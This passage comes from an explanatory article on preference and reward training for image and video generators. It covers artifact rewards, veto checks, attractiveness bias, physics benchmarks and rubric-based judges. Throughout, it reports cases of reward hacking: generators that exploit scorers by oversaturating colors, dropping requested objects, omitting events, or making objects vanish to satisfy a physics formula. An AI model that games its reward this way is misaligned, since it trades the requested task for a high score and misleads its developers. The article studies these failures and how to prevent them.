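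HPS produced oversaturated colors, while the detector and the VLM led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects. But structural artifacts appeared under every reward, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The rewards did little to discourage these artifacts. The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture made from the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. A widely used aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%, so it tended to favor the flawed pictures. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, at 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since it can still recognize a distorted racket as a racket.

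Hong's group then built ArtifactReward, a reward for avoiding artifacts, from about 200 labelled pictures. They asked a small VLM whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts, and used its mistakes on the labelled pictures to rewrite the question automatically. The final prompt mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the VLM gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

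ArtifactReward ranked 80% of the 202 pairs correctly, though any overlap between those pairs and the labelled pictures would inflate that figure. The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and trained Janus-Pro again. The table shows GPT-4o's realism ratings for the resulting pictures from the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Reward used in training | 1B, without ArtifactReward | 1B, with it | 7B, without ArtifactReward | 7B, with it |
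| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Prompt-matching VLM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. On the small model, the other rewards had also raised it somewhat, so training may have failed to remove many of that model's artifacts rather than caused them. The larger model is a clearer case of reward hacking, because training on HPS alone made its pictures less realistic.

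However, GPT-4o did poorly in Parthasarathy's anatomy test, so the realism scores it gave may reflect more natural colors as much as better bodies. When the researchers added ArtifactReward to HPS on the small model, the beauty score from GPT-4o fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which they attribute to less exaggerated color.

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the same problem in the second image generator from Krea, a commercial developer. When the team optimized only for aesthetics and prompt-following, the generator could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose VLM judges often missed these errors, so the team trained a separate reward model to detect them.

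### A judge trained on five million votes

Collecting many more human choices doesn't solve the problem by itself. Arena runs a public leaderboard where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), roughly ten times as many examples as the original Pick-a-Pic. They then trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, to produce pictures that the reward model scores higher.

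The score kept rising during training, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then fell. The researchers measured quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the pictures with the original generator's, and the trained generator never won more than 50.7% of the comparisons. Its pictures looked at least as good as before, but they left out more and more of what the prompts described. With a single score, a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object, and beauty was evidently easier to improve. The same kind of training on another generator, Ideogram 4, produced a win rate of 26.6%.

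Ban's group added written checks to the reward. A language model turned each training prompt into an average of about 18 yes/no questions about the requested content, and a VLM answered them for each picture. A second list checked for unwanted additions, but only when the prompt called for strict adherence. A prompt like "Cat in red moccasins" does not, because it leaves the generator free to invent a background.

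The team then looked through 205 failures of a generator trained this way and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made illustrations look like photographs. The researchers wrote a check for each problem and used the checks as a veto on the preference reward:

$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is how far the picture's preference score is above or below the average for the training batch, in standard deviations. The veto $v$ is 1 if a check finds a problem and 0 if not. Training uses $\bar{z}$ in place of $z$.

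Suppose a picture scores 1.5 on preference and 0.4 on requested content, but contains garbled text. Without the veto, its total reward would be 1.9. The veto cancels the preference score, leaving 0.4. A clean picture that scores 0.6 on preference and 0.4 on content gets 1.0, so training favors the clean picture. If the garbled picture had scored −0.8 on preference, the veto would have left that penalty in place.

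Passing a check never earns points. Awarding points for passing gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. If clean text earned points, a generator could earn them with a dull picture that contained no text.

The next table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two different judges.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
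| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| All of these, plus veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The veto barely changed the overall win rate. But the generators trained with and without it tended to fail on different prompts, so the researchers averaged the two models' weights and got a better generator than either.

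People also voted on the results in blind comparisons on Arena's leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev rose 69 points, from 1,132.8 to 1,202.1. On the Elo scale, that means people would choose the new version over the original about 60% of the time. The version without the veto reached 1,190.3, and the 12-point difference is within the margin of error. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the preference reward with the two checklists.

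Neither veto covers malformed bodies, but developers could use an artifact detector as another veto. A false alarm would do limited harm, because it could cancel a picture's positive preference reward but not make that reward negative. However, a picture in which the hands are out of view would keep its full reward, so the generator might still learn to hide hands.

### When people's choices are the problem

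A reward model can also predict people's choices correctly and still steer a generator in the wrong direction, because those choices depend on more than image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, even when they were told to judge only image quality.

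Preference scorers also favor attractive faces. The researchers edited 40 features of faces one at a time, and attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore and two later versions of HPS. In one example, four preference scorers rated an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, above an unattractive one from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, although the Stable Diffusion image had visible artifacts.

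A generator optimized against such a scorer may ignore the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked several generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPS score. After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces from one generator, PixArt-α, measured by a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPS score rose too, even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt.

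Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a similar problem with emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to make them look sad, angry or afraid. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 gave the angry picture the higher score only 19% of the time. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on an earlier HPS model, usually drew neutral or cheerful faces when prompted for a negative emotion.

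### Where does the "AI look" come from?

Many generated pictures have shiny surfaces, waxy skin, bright light and strongly blurred backgrounds, which users call the "AI look". According to the headline of Vargas's July 2026 test, image generators have entered the "fake premium" era. Preference training is an obvious possible cause, since people often choose bright, polished pictures.

There is good evidence that preference training makes the look stronger. Guo's group wrote 300 prompts for deliberately unconventional pictures, with features such as poor lighting or clashing colors, and compared generators before and after preference training. They used HPSv3 to measure how conventionally attractive the results were, so a high score suggests that the generator ignored the request. The average rose from 9.1 for FLUX.1-dev to 12.8 for DanceFlux, its preference-trained version. For Stable Diffusion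 3.5 Medium, it rose from 6.5 to 10.7 after training on PickScore.

The scorers themselves are strongly biased toward polished pictures. Guo and colleagues started with 2,928 photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or similar effects, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each one. They scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Hong's group saw oversaturated colors after training on HPS, which suggests the same bias.

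But the look may begin before preference training. In 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator designed to avoid it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls oversaturated textures "a known issue" but doesn't explain them. Krea, quoted at length in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), partly blames how developers choose training pictures. Many use the aesthetic scorer LAION Aesthetics, which Krea found was biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. A generator trained on pictures chosen this way would inherit those biases.

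AI-generated pictures in the training data are another possible source. Lee and colleagues report that even a small proportion of them biases a generator's output. For Krea 2, they tried to remove all such pictures and used quality scores only to discard the worst images. High saturation and texture problems were still common in early versions of the generator, before preference training began, and further training on a small set of hand-picked pictures helped correct them. So preference training can't be the only cause, and neither biased filtering nor AI-generated training data seems to explain this case well.

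Prompts can also produce the look. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* compares FLUX.1 Krea with an OpenAI model and criticizes the OpenAI portrait for its heavily blurred background. But the prompt, which another AI model had written from a photograph, asked for "a soft bokeh effect", which means a blurred background. Users who have a language model expand their prompts may be asking for part of this look without knowing it.

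Krea also blames averaging different people's tastes. If one person loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings, a generator trained on both sets of choices may satisfy neither. Krea therefore tuned FLUX.1 Krea to a narrower taste. On the prompts from Guo's group, its pictures scored 7.7, lower than FLUX.1-dev's 9.1, so it followed the unconventional requests better. FLUX.1 Krea also started from a rawer version of the model, which could explain the result equally well. Still, the result shows that a generator can go through preference training without becoming glossier than comparable models. Most likely, the look has several causes, and training on broad, averaged preferences makes it worse.

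### Comparing the defenses

The most common defense is to keep the generator close to the original model. Engineers reduce the reward as the generator's outputs drift further from the original's. This limits how far the generator can exploit the judge, but also how much it can improve, as Li, Shi and colleagues found with anatomy.

When Lee and colleagues trained a generator with DPO, it often became less likely to produce either picture in a pair. Later in training, this drift caused fine-grained artifacts. The team changed the DPO loss to reduce the drift.

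Stopping early is simple, but it requires a measure of quality other than the reward. Ban and colleagues saved each generator at five points during training and kept the version that Gemini rated highest. With the preference reward alone, even the best version only matched the original in Gemini's ratings, and GPT-5.4 gave it a win rate of 41.7%. Choosing among several versions with one judge also favors those the judge overrates, so developers need a second judge or human voters to confirm the choice.

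Combining rewards has worked better, provided that each new reward detects something the others miss. Hong's group found that HPS and an object detector together still allowed artifacts, because neither reliably penalized them. Adding ArtifactReward helped because it targeted artifacts directly. The content checklist helped Ban's group because their preference reward did not penalize missing objects. But somebody has to notice a problem before they can write a check for it, and Ban's team had to inspect hundreds of failures to find two such problems.

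Developers can also correct a known bias in the judge. Mannering and colleagues adjusted preference scores to reduce the influence of attractiveness as much as they could. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested only the scores, so it isn't clear how a generator trained on the adjusted scores would behave.

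New human labels can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for. If the generator starts to exploit the judge, people can compare its latest pictures, and engineers can retrain the judge on their choices. In experiments by Christiano's group, retraining on new comparisons sometimes worked better than collecting all the comparisons at the start. Krea did something close to this. Its own staff, who knew the generator's quirks, labeled pictures during development, and Krea trained its aesthetic reward on those labels. But its report doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the other changes. Mao and colleagues showed that regular retraining helps, though they updated PickScore with reference pictures instead of new human choices.

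Collecting more votes helps less. When Ban's group trained the reward model on 100,000 votes and used it with the content and additions checks, the resulting generator beat the original 60.7% of the time. With more than fifty times as many votes, the figure was 64.2%.

New votes also can't correct a bias that the voters share, such as the one toward attractive faces. Asking voters a different question may help a little. In Mannering's experiment, attractiveness had less influence on people who ranked the faces by image quality than on those who ranked them by aesthetic preference, although it affected both groups.

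## Do these methods also work for physically impossible scenes?

A still picture shows a physical error, such as a reflection with three legs, all at once, but in a video every frame can look right while the sequence is impossible. For example, a cup may start sliding before a robot's gripper touches it. *Video Generation Models* also notes that small errors build up from frame to frame and that reliable labels for motion are scarce and expensive.

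Physics also differs from anatomy because formulas describe parts of it exactly, such as the path of a thrown ball, whereas nobody can write a formula for a correct hand. But people are poor judges of some physical errors, such as wrong shadows and reflections, so their choices may contain little information about those errors.

### Measuring physical plausibility

One common test is VideoPhy-2. According to *PhyEvolve* (2026), it has 3,940 prompts based on 197 real-world actions, and 590 of those prompts form the original test set. A judge gives each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it matches the prompt and one for physical common sense. A video passes if both scores are at least 4. The prompt score is necessary because a video in which almost nothing moves breaks few physical laws.

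VideoPhy-2 comes with an automatic judge that gives overall scores. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyRubric*, used specific checks instead, which they wrote for each prompt before anyone saw a video. For a prompt about switching on a desk lamp, one check fails if the lamp lights but the desk beneath it stays dark. The worst failure sets the highest physics score a video can get:

- 1 if the scene is impossible, for example because one object passes through another
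- 2 if the main event goes wrong
- 3 if there is another clear violation
- 4 if there is only a small visual flaw

Each further failure from the first three groups lowers the score by one point, to a minimum of 1. An automatic system proposed the verdicts, and people checked each one against the video.

Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, compares generated videos with real ones. As *GEOPHYS* (2026) describes it, the test uses 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles. A generator receives either one frame from just before an event, such as one domino hitting the next, or the three seconds of film leading up to it. It must then produce the next five seconds. Software marks the pixels that change in the real and generated videos and measures how well the movement matches in place, time and amount.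 A score of 100 means the videos match as closely as two real recordings of the same experiment.

The table shows recent results on VideoPhy-2 from *PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) and on Physics-IQ from *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models.

| Test | Generator | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoPhy-2, with its own automatic judge | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 15.3% pass |
| | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 15.1% pass |
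| VideoPhy-2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Veo 3.1 | 50.3% pass |
| | Sora 2 | 53.7% pass |
| PhyRubric, November 2026 | Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 44.2% pass |
| | Veo 3.1 | 36.2% pass |
| | CogVideoX1.5-5B (open model) | 5.3% pass |
| Physics-IQ, from one frame, June 2026 | Cosmos3-Super | 43.8 out of 100 |
| Physics-IQ, from three seconds of film, June 2026 | Cosmos3-Super | 59.7 out of 100 |

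Changing the judge on VideoPhy-2 more than tripled the pass rates and reversed the order of the two models. Comparing pass rates therefore means little unless they come from the same judge. Asking the judge detailed questions doesn't fully solve this. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered specific questions about the physics of each video, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.48 with people's overall ratings. When people answered the questions, the correlation was only 0.57.

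PhyRubric's results are probably the most trustworthy of these, because people verified them. The prompts described simple everyday events and stated the outcome, yet even the best generator failed more than half the time. Many failures occurred because the generator didn't show what the prompt described. Chen, Kang and colleagues found that generators often avoid physical errors by leaving out the event, since the lamp, for example, can't respond incorrectly if nobody turns its switch.

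Physics-IQ doesn't need a judge, but it has other problems. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and revised 57.6% of its samples. The rankings of six generators on the original and revised versions agreed only moderately, and about a quarter of the model pairs changed order.

Comparing a video with a single real outcome can also favor vague predictions. Suppose a ball is equally likely to stop one meter to the left or one meter to the right. A generator that always picks one side is exactly right half the time and two meters off the other half, so its average squared error is 2. A generator that always puts the ball in the middle, where the real ball never stops, has an average squared error of 1. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) investigates a related effect, in which generators can score higher on physics benchmarks when they use fewer denoising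 steps, possibly because their predictions vary less.

### Where the better video comes from

Preference training needs a better and a worse example, and four projects obtained the better one in different ways. *PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people choose between generated videos, while *PhysCorr* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2025) used a learned scorer to choose. Cai and colleagues used real videos as the better examples. *RobotAPO* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2026) did too, but matched each real video to a failed one with the same instruction and first frame.

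| Method | Better video | Worse video | Training data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysMaster | Generated, chosen by people | Generated, rejected by people | 500 labelled samples | Physics score on the first VideoPhy rose from 0.29 to 0.40 |
| PhysCorr | Generated, highest score | Generated, lowest score | 108 pairs | Mechanics score on VBench-2 rose from 60.9 to 62.6 |
| PhyGDPO | Real | Generated | About 17,000 real videos | Pass rate on VideoPhy-2 rose from 12.9% to 16.3% |
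| RobotAPO | Real, same first frame | Generated, with a visible failure | 10,000 pairs | Robot's success rate rose from 33% to 65% |

The results aren't directly comparable because each project used a different test and starting model.

PhysMaster shows that a few hundred human choices can improve a video generator's physics. The generator continues a video from a first frame, and an added network extracts physical cues from that frame. Ji and colleagues first gave both networks ordinary training on videos of physical events, which raised the physics score from 0.29 to 0.33. Training on people's choices then raised it to 0.40. In a separate study, people compared videos from the original generator, the version with ordinary training and the final version, and preferred the final one 67% of the time for moving solid objects and 71% for fluids.

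PhysCorr used fewer pairs and gained less. Its scorer adds a measure of how similar neighboring frames are to a score based on a small VLM's answers to two questions about the video's mechanics. The researchers trained the scorer on human ratings of about 3,000 videos, so it still depends on what people notice. A frozen video would do very well on the first measure. The amount of motion hardly changed after training, so the generator doesn't seem to have exploited this. But the mechanics score rose by less than two points, the materials score fell slightly, and the paper gives no margins of error for either.

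Real videos are useful because their physics is correct even where a rater would miss an error. PhyGDPO compares one real video with several generated ones for the same prompt, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{real video wins}) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{r_j}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the real video's score, and $r_j$ is the score of the $j$th of the $m$ generated videos. If the real video scores 1 higher than each of three generated ones, it wins 48% of the time, compared with 73% against one. To save computation, each training step uses only one of the generated videos, and those with worse physics count more.

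After training, 96 of the generator's 590 test videos passed, compared with 76 before training and 90 for Veo 3.1. The six-video lead over Veo is very small, but people also preferred the trained generator's physics to Veo's in 64% of comparisons and to the original generator's in 87%. The bad examples again seem to help. On a smaller version of the generator, ordinary training on real videos raised the pass rate from 12.3% to 12.8%, while training on both real and generated videos raised it to 14.1%.

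However, the real and generated videos share only a prompt, so the generator could learn to imitate camera shake or film grain in addition to physics.

Judging videos on physics alone can also favour ones that don't match the prompt. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of videos labelled for physical plausibility. In 51.5% of the pairs, the physically better video matched the prompt less well. In one pair, the physically better video showed bubbles rising correctly around a submerged lemon, but the prompt had asked for a slice of lemon. A figure so close to half suggests that the two qualities are almost unrelated, so labels for physical plausibility do little to ensure that a video matches its prompt.

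Meng and colleagues therefore reduced the influence of such pairs. If the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser, the pair gets a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is $e^{\Delta S / \tau}$, where $\Delta S$ is the winner's prompt-match score minus the loser's and $\tau$ is 0.02. A difference of −0.02 gives a weight of 0.37, and a difference of −0.10 gives less than 0.01. They report that this improved physical plausibility while keeping videos closer to their prompts than ordinary DPO did.

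### Testing the videos on a robot

RobotAPO has the most practical test of the four. Some researchers use generated videos as plans for robot arms. Software works out the arm's movements from the video, and the real arm repeats them. If the gripper in the video closes too early, the real gripper will too.

Li, Jing and colleagues generated 40,000 videos of robot tasks. Annotators reviewed 12,935 of them and kept 10,000 with a visible physical failure. The most common failure, at 29%, was an object that moved or changed without proper contact. In others, objects passed through each other or hung in the air after the robot let go. The team paired each failure with a real recording of the same task from the same first frame. These pairs are less closely matched than ASAP's damaged pictures, since a failed video can contain several faults and may differ from the recording in other ways.

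The method also produces new failures during training. A second add-on to the generator learns to favor the failed videos. Starting from a noisy version of a successful video, the method blends the two networks' predictions:

$$u_h = u_\pi + \lambda\,(u_a - u_\pi)$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the prediction of the generator in training, $u_a$ is the prediction of the failure-seeking add-on, and $\lambda$ is a small number. The blend is a video moved slightly toward failure, and it serves as an additional loser. As the generator improves, the add-on keeps searching for mistakes the generator still makes.

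The robot then attempted 51 pick-and-place trials with videos from each version of the generator. The researchers didn't filter the videos or correct the movements.

| Training | Successful trials out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training only | 17 |
| Plain DPO on the 10,000 pairs | 23 |
| RobotAPO without the failure-seeking add-on | 25 |
| Full RobotAPO | 33 |

RobotAPO's gain over ordinary training is 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 49. Its gain over plain DPO, a simpler form of preference training, is 20 points, but the interval runs from −2 to 41, so the trials don't establish that RobotAPO is better than DPO.

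The generator could also have learned to copy the look of the real recordings. To check this, the team made new pairs in which both videos were generated. For each pair, a classifier trained on the annotators' labels chose the least and most flawed of ten attempts. On a five-point automatic physics score, ordinary training scored 3.04, RobotAPO with these pairs 3.29, and RobotAPO with real winners 3.49. More than half of the improvement remained without real videos in the pairs. Plain DPO on the generated pairs scored 3.06.

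### Rewards from Newton's laws

For some kinds of motion, engineers can replace the judge with a formula. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called NewtonRewards. The paper uses five simple motions: free fall, a horizontal throw, an upward throw, and sliding down or up a ramp. The forces on the object stay constant while it is in the air or sliding, so its acceleration should too.

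Software first estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$, which is how far things move between frame $t$ and the next one. Training then reduces this quantity:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

If a falling ball moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels, the formula gives (6 − 8 + 2)², or 0. If it moves 2, 4 and then 4 pixels, the formula gives (4 − 8 + 2)², or 4. The formula doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error, and it can detect a change in acceleration too small for a viewer to see.

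But the formula requires only constant acceleration, so a ball that falls upward or hangs motionless also satisfies it. The generator learned an even simpler way to satisfy it, by making the object disappear. To prevent this, the researchers added a second term that compares the video's visual features with those of a simulated video of the same event.

| Training | Acceleration error | Overlap with the simulated object | Average improvement on five measures |
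| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula only | 23.8% lower | 5.6% better | 8.1% |
| Comparison of features only | 0.2% higher | 3.8% better | 0.3% |
| Both | 8.5% lower | 14.8% better | 9.8% |

Training on the formula alone gave the best acceleration figure, but objects vanished. This is a clear case of reward hacking, even though the reward was based on an exact law. Using both terms gave better results overall. It also reduced acceleration error by 16% on faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training. An earlier method, which rewards the generator for matching the optical flow of the simulated video, improved results by 7.6% on average, so the advantage of using Newton's law was modest.

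The method covers very little of what people ask video generators to make. It assumes a still background and a fixed camera, because a moving camera would make everything appear to move. It would also penalize a correct bounce, since a ball's acceleration changes suddenly when it hits the floor. No comparably simple formula describes a person climbing stairs or a glass breaking. Le and colleagues argue that the same approach could work for any physical law whose quantities software can estimate from a video, but a person or another program would still have to determine which law applies to which part of the scene.

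### Errors that people don't see

Exact rules can also be used for still pictures. Besides the converging lines of shadows and reflections, perspective requires that parallel lines in a scene, such as the edges of a straight road, meet at a single vanishing point in the picture, unless they run parallel to the picture.

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied these tests to pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The scenes looked plausible, but their perspective, shadows and reflections didn't reliably follow the rules. Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the idea. They began with generated pictures that a simple detector had misclassified as real, then trained three classifiers using only geometric information extracted from the pictures. One used an estimate of the perspective at each point, another used the lines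 in the picture, and the third used the outlines of objects and their shadows. All three reliably separated generated pictures from real ones.

These results are from much older generators. Newer evidence, such as the low physics scores in *GenOlympiad*, comes from judging whole pictures instead of measuring lines, so it doesn't show how often current generators get shadows or perspective wrong.

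Training on people's choices is unlikely to correct such errors. Suppose two pictures differ only in a shadow, and people choose the correct one 55% of the time. The majority of 101 independent votes would then be right about 84% of the time, so collecting more votes would help. But if people can't see the error at all, they choose the correct picture 50% of the time, and collecting more votes doesn't help. A reward model or VLM trained to predict those choices won't learn to detect the error either.

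The correction has to come from something other than raters' opinions. Real photographs and simulations have correct shadows, so they can serve as the preferred images in training pairs, but a pair that differs in many ways teaches the generator little about shadows. A measured rule can target the error directly. For example, engineers could penalize a generator when lines drawn from its shadows through the objects casting them don't meet at a single point. They would need software that reliably matches each shadow to its object, and a second reward for including shadows, because a picture without any would pass the test.

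## Can the judgement be written down afterwards, and does this hold for text?

A reward model can predict which of two pictures people will choose, but its scores come without reasons. If a program could turn the same choices into a list of written criteria, developers could read the list, correct it and give it to any judge. Researchers call such a list a rubric or a constitution. They developed most of the methods for producing these lists on pairs of chatbot answers before applying them to pictures.

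Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, derive a list in five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers along with the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. For each pair, it picks the answer that the principle favors or marks the principle as irrelevant.
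5. The program keeps the principles that agree best with people's choices, and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

The researchers then give the list to a language model and have it predict choices that were not used to make the list. In one test they reversed the labels in a set of 648 human choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. Without a list, the model matched 34% of the reversed labels. With a list derived from half of the set, it matched 61% of the other half. On the original labels the list made little difference, because the model already matched most of them without it. A model can therefore predict choices well when given a list while making little use of it.

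Lists of principles derived from raters' choices can reveal habits that few raters would admit to. Across three collections of choices, people picked the "overly lengthy" answer in 52% to 58% of the pairs where that description applied. In two of them, when only one answer had a numbered list, people picked it more than 70% of the time. But these principles only correlate with the choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists may fit the same data equally well, and that none of them proves what the raters were thinking.

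Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, do the same for generated pictures and also learn how much each rule should count. They start with 256 pairs, and a VLM explains each choice and turns its explanation into rules. A second VLM then checks every picture against every rule. The score of picture $x$ for prompt $c$ is

$$s(x, c) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x, c)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the picture satisfies rule $j$, and $w_j$ is that rule's weight. The researchers choose the weights that minimize

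$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(s(x_w^i, c^i) - s(x_l^i, c^i)\big)$$

The second sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss over the pairs of winners and losers. The first sum pushes the weights of weak or redundant rules to zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and the program drops those rules. The program then finds pairs that the remaining rules get wrong, has a VLM diagnose what is missing, and adds new rules. After ten rounds, the list has about twenty rules.

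One list, derived from the choices behind HPSv3, includes a rule to "avoid anatomical distortions" and draw hands reliably, with a weight of 0.75. The top rule, which asks for detailed textures such as skin pores, has a weight of 2.03. Suppose one picture has convincing skin ($p$ = 0.9) and a bad hand (0.2), and another has plainer skin (0.5) and a good hand (0.9). On these two rules alone, the picture with the bad hand scores higher, by 1.98 to 1.69.

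A developer who reads that list can see the problem and raise the weight on anatomy, which is much harder to do inside a reward model. But the list doesn't define a distortion, just as the earlier checklist didn't define "plausible" knuckles.

### How much of the choice do the rules predict?

Kao's group tested the rules on two sets of human choices. One came from the same collection as the 256 pairs. The other, MMRB2, consists of experts' choices between pictures from newer generators.

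| Judge | Matches choices from the same collection | Matches choices in MMRB2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv3 reward model | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash with the rules | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash without rules | 65.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the rules | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without rules | 60.4% | 59.4% |

The unexplained reward model is four points ahead of the best judge with rules on choices like those it was trained on. It is far behind on the newer pictures, but not because of the rules, since Gemini did just as well without them. The rules did help the VLMs score one picture at a time, which is harder than comparing two side by side, as the VLMs without rules did. A score for a single picture is more convenient for training a generator.

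Kao and colleagues also used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Thirty people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the rule-trained generator's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The other three pictures came from the original generator, a version trained on a reward model's score, and a version trained on rules from an earlier method. The researchers encouraged people to focus on whether the picture matched the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the rules reduced malformed bodies.

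For text, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often derived principles correctly predict choices, across three collections of choices and six language models. On average, the predictions were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors are probably due to noise that no method could predict, since even people got only 68% right in Pick-a-Pic.

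Clifford's group also found that a list of principles doesn't fully determine a verdict. They applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model judged each pair using the whole list. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time, and the first was more accurate, at 64.5% compared with 60.7%.

The difference arises because a list doesn't specify what to do when one answer is more polite and the other is shorter. The language model then decides by its own preferences, so "some of the accuracy belongs to the judge's implicit policy". When the researchers rewrote weak principles using examples where they had failed, agreement rose to 78% and the accuracy gap nearly closed. But models still interpreted the principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer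 it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model was asked twice.

Some results for text are more favorable to written criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge answers by it. Their judge averaged 70.1 across several benchmarks, while the best comparable judge without rubrics scored 61.7. *Open Rubric System* (2026) also reports that judging by rubrics beats strong reward models on standard tests.

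Many of the benchmarks that Liu's group used test whether an answer follows instructions, so the prompt often contains the criterion. In one example, a user asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without rubrics rated a longer answer higher, while the rubric-based judge flagged it for breaking the limit. A prompt for a portrait gives no such easily checked criterion for a normal hand.

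Liu's group also discarded every rubric that failed to reproduce the original choice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a similar check for pictures, which refines or discards rubrics that fail. This removes bad explanations, but it may also remove the choices that are hardest to explain. If a person rejects a face because it looks subtly wrong, and the model can't find the reason, that choice drops out of the data. The surviving rubrics would then contain too many reasons that are easy to put into words, which people also favor when they have to justify a choice of jam.

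A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, a study of reward models for text with experiments from 2026, rubrics that a reward model wrote for itself lowered its accuracy. In related work on pictures, Burgess and colleagues found that labelled examples helped some VLMs find flaws far more than tuned instructions did.

### Prose that sounds like a machine

Many people find the style of chatbot text recognizable and irritating. It is more like the "AI look" of generated pictures than like a sixth finger, because each sentence may be acceptable on its own.

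Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested who can recognize AI-written text. They collected 150 articles from American publications and had language models write 150 more under the same titles. On the first 60 articles, four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, close to guessing. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. A majority vote of those five was wrong on one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

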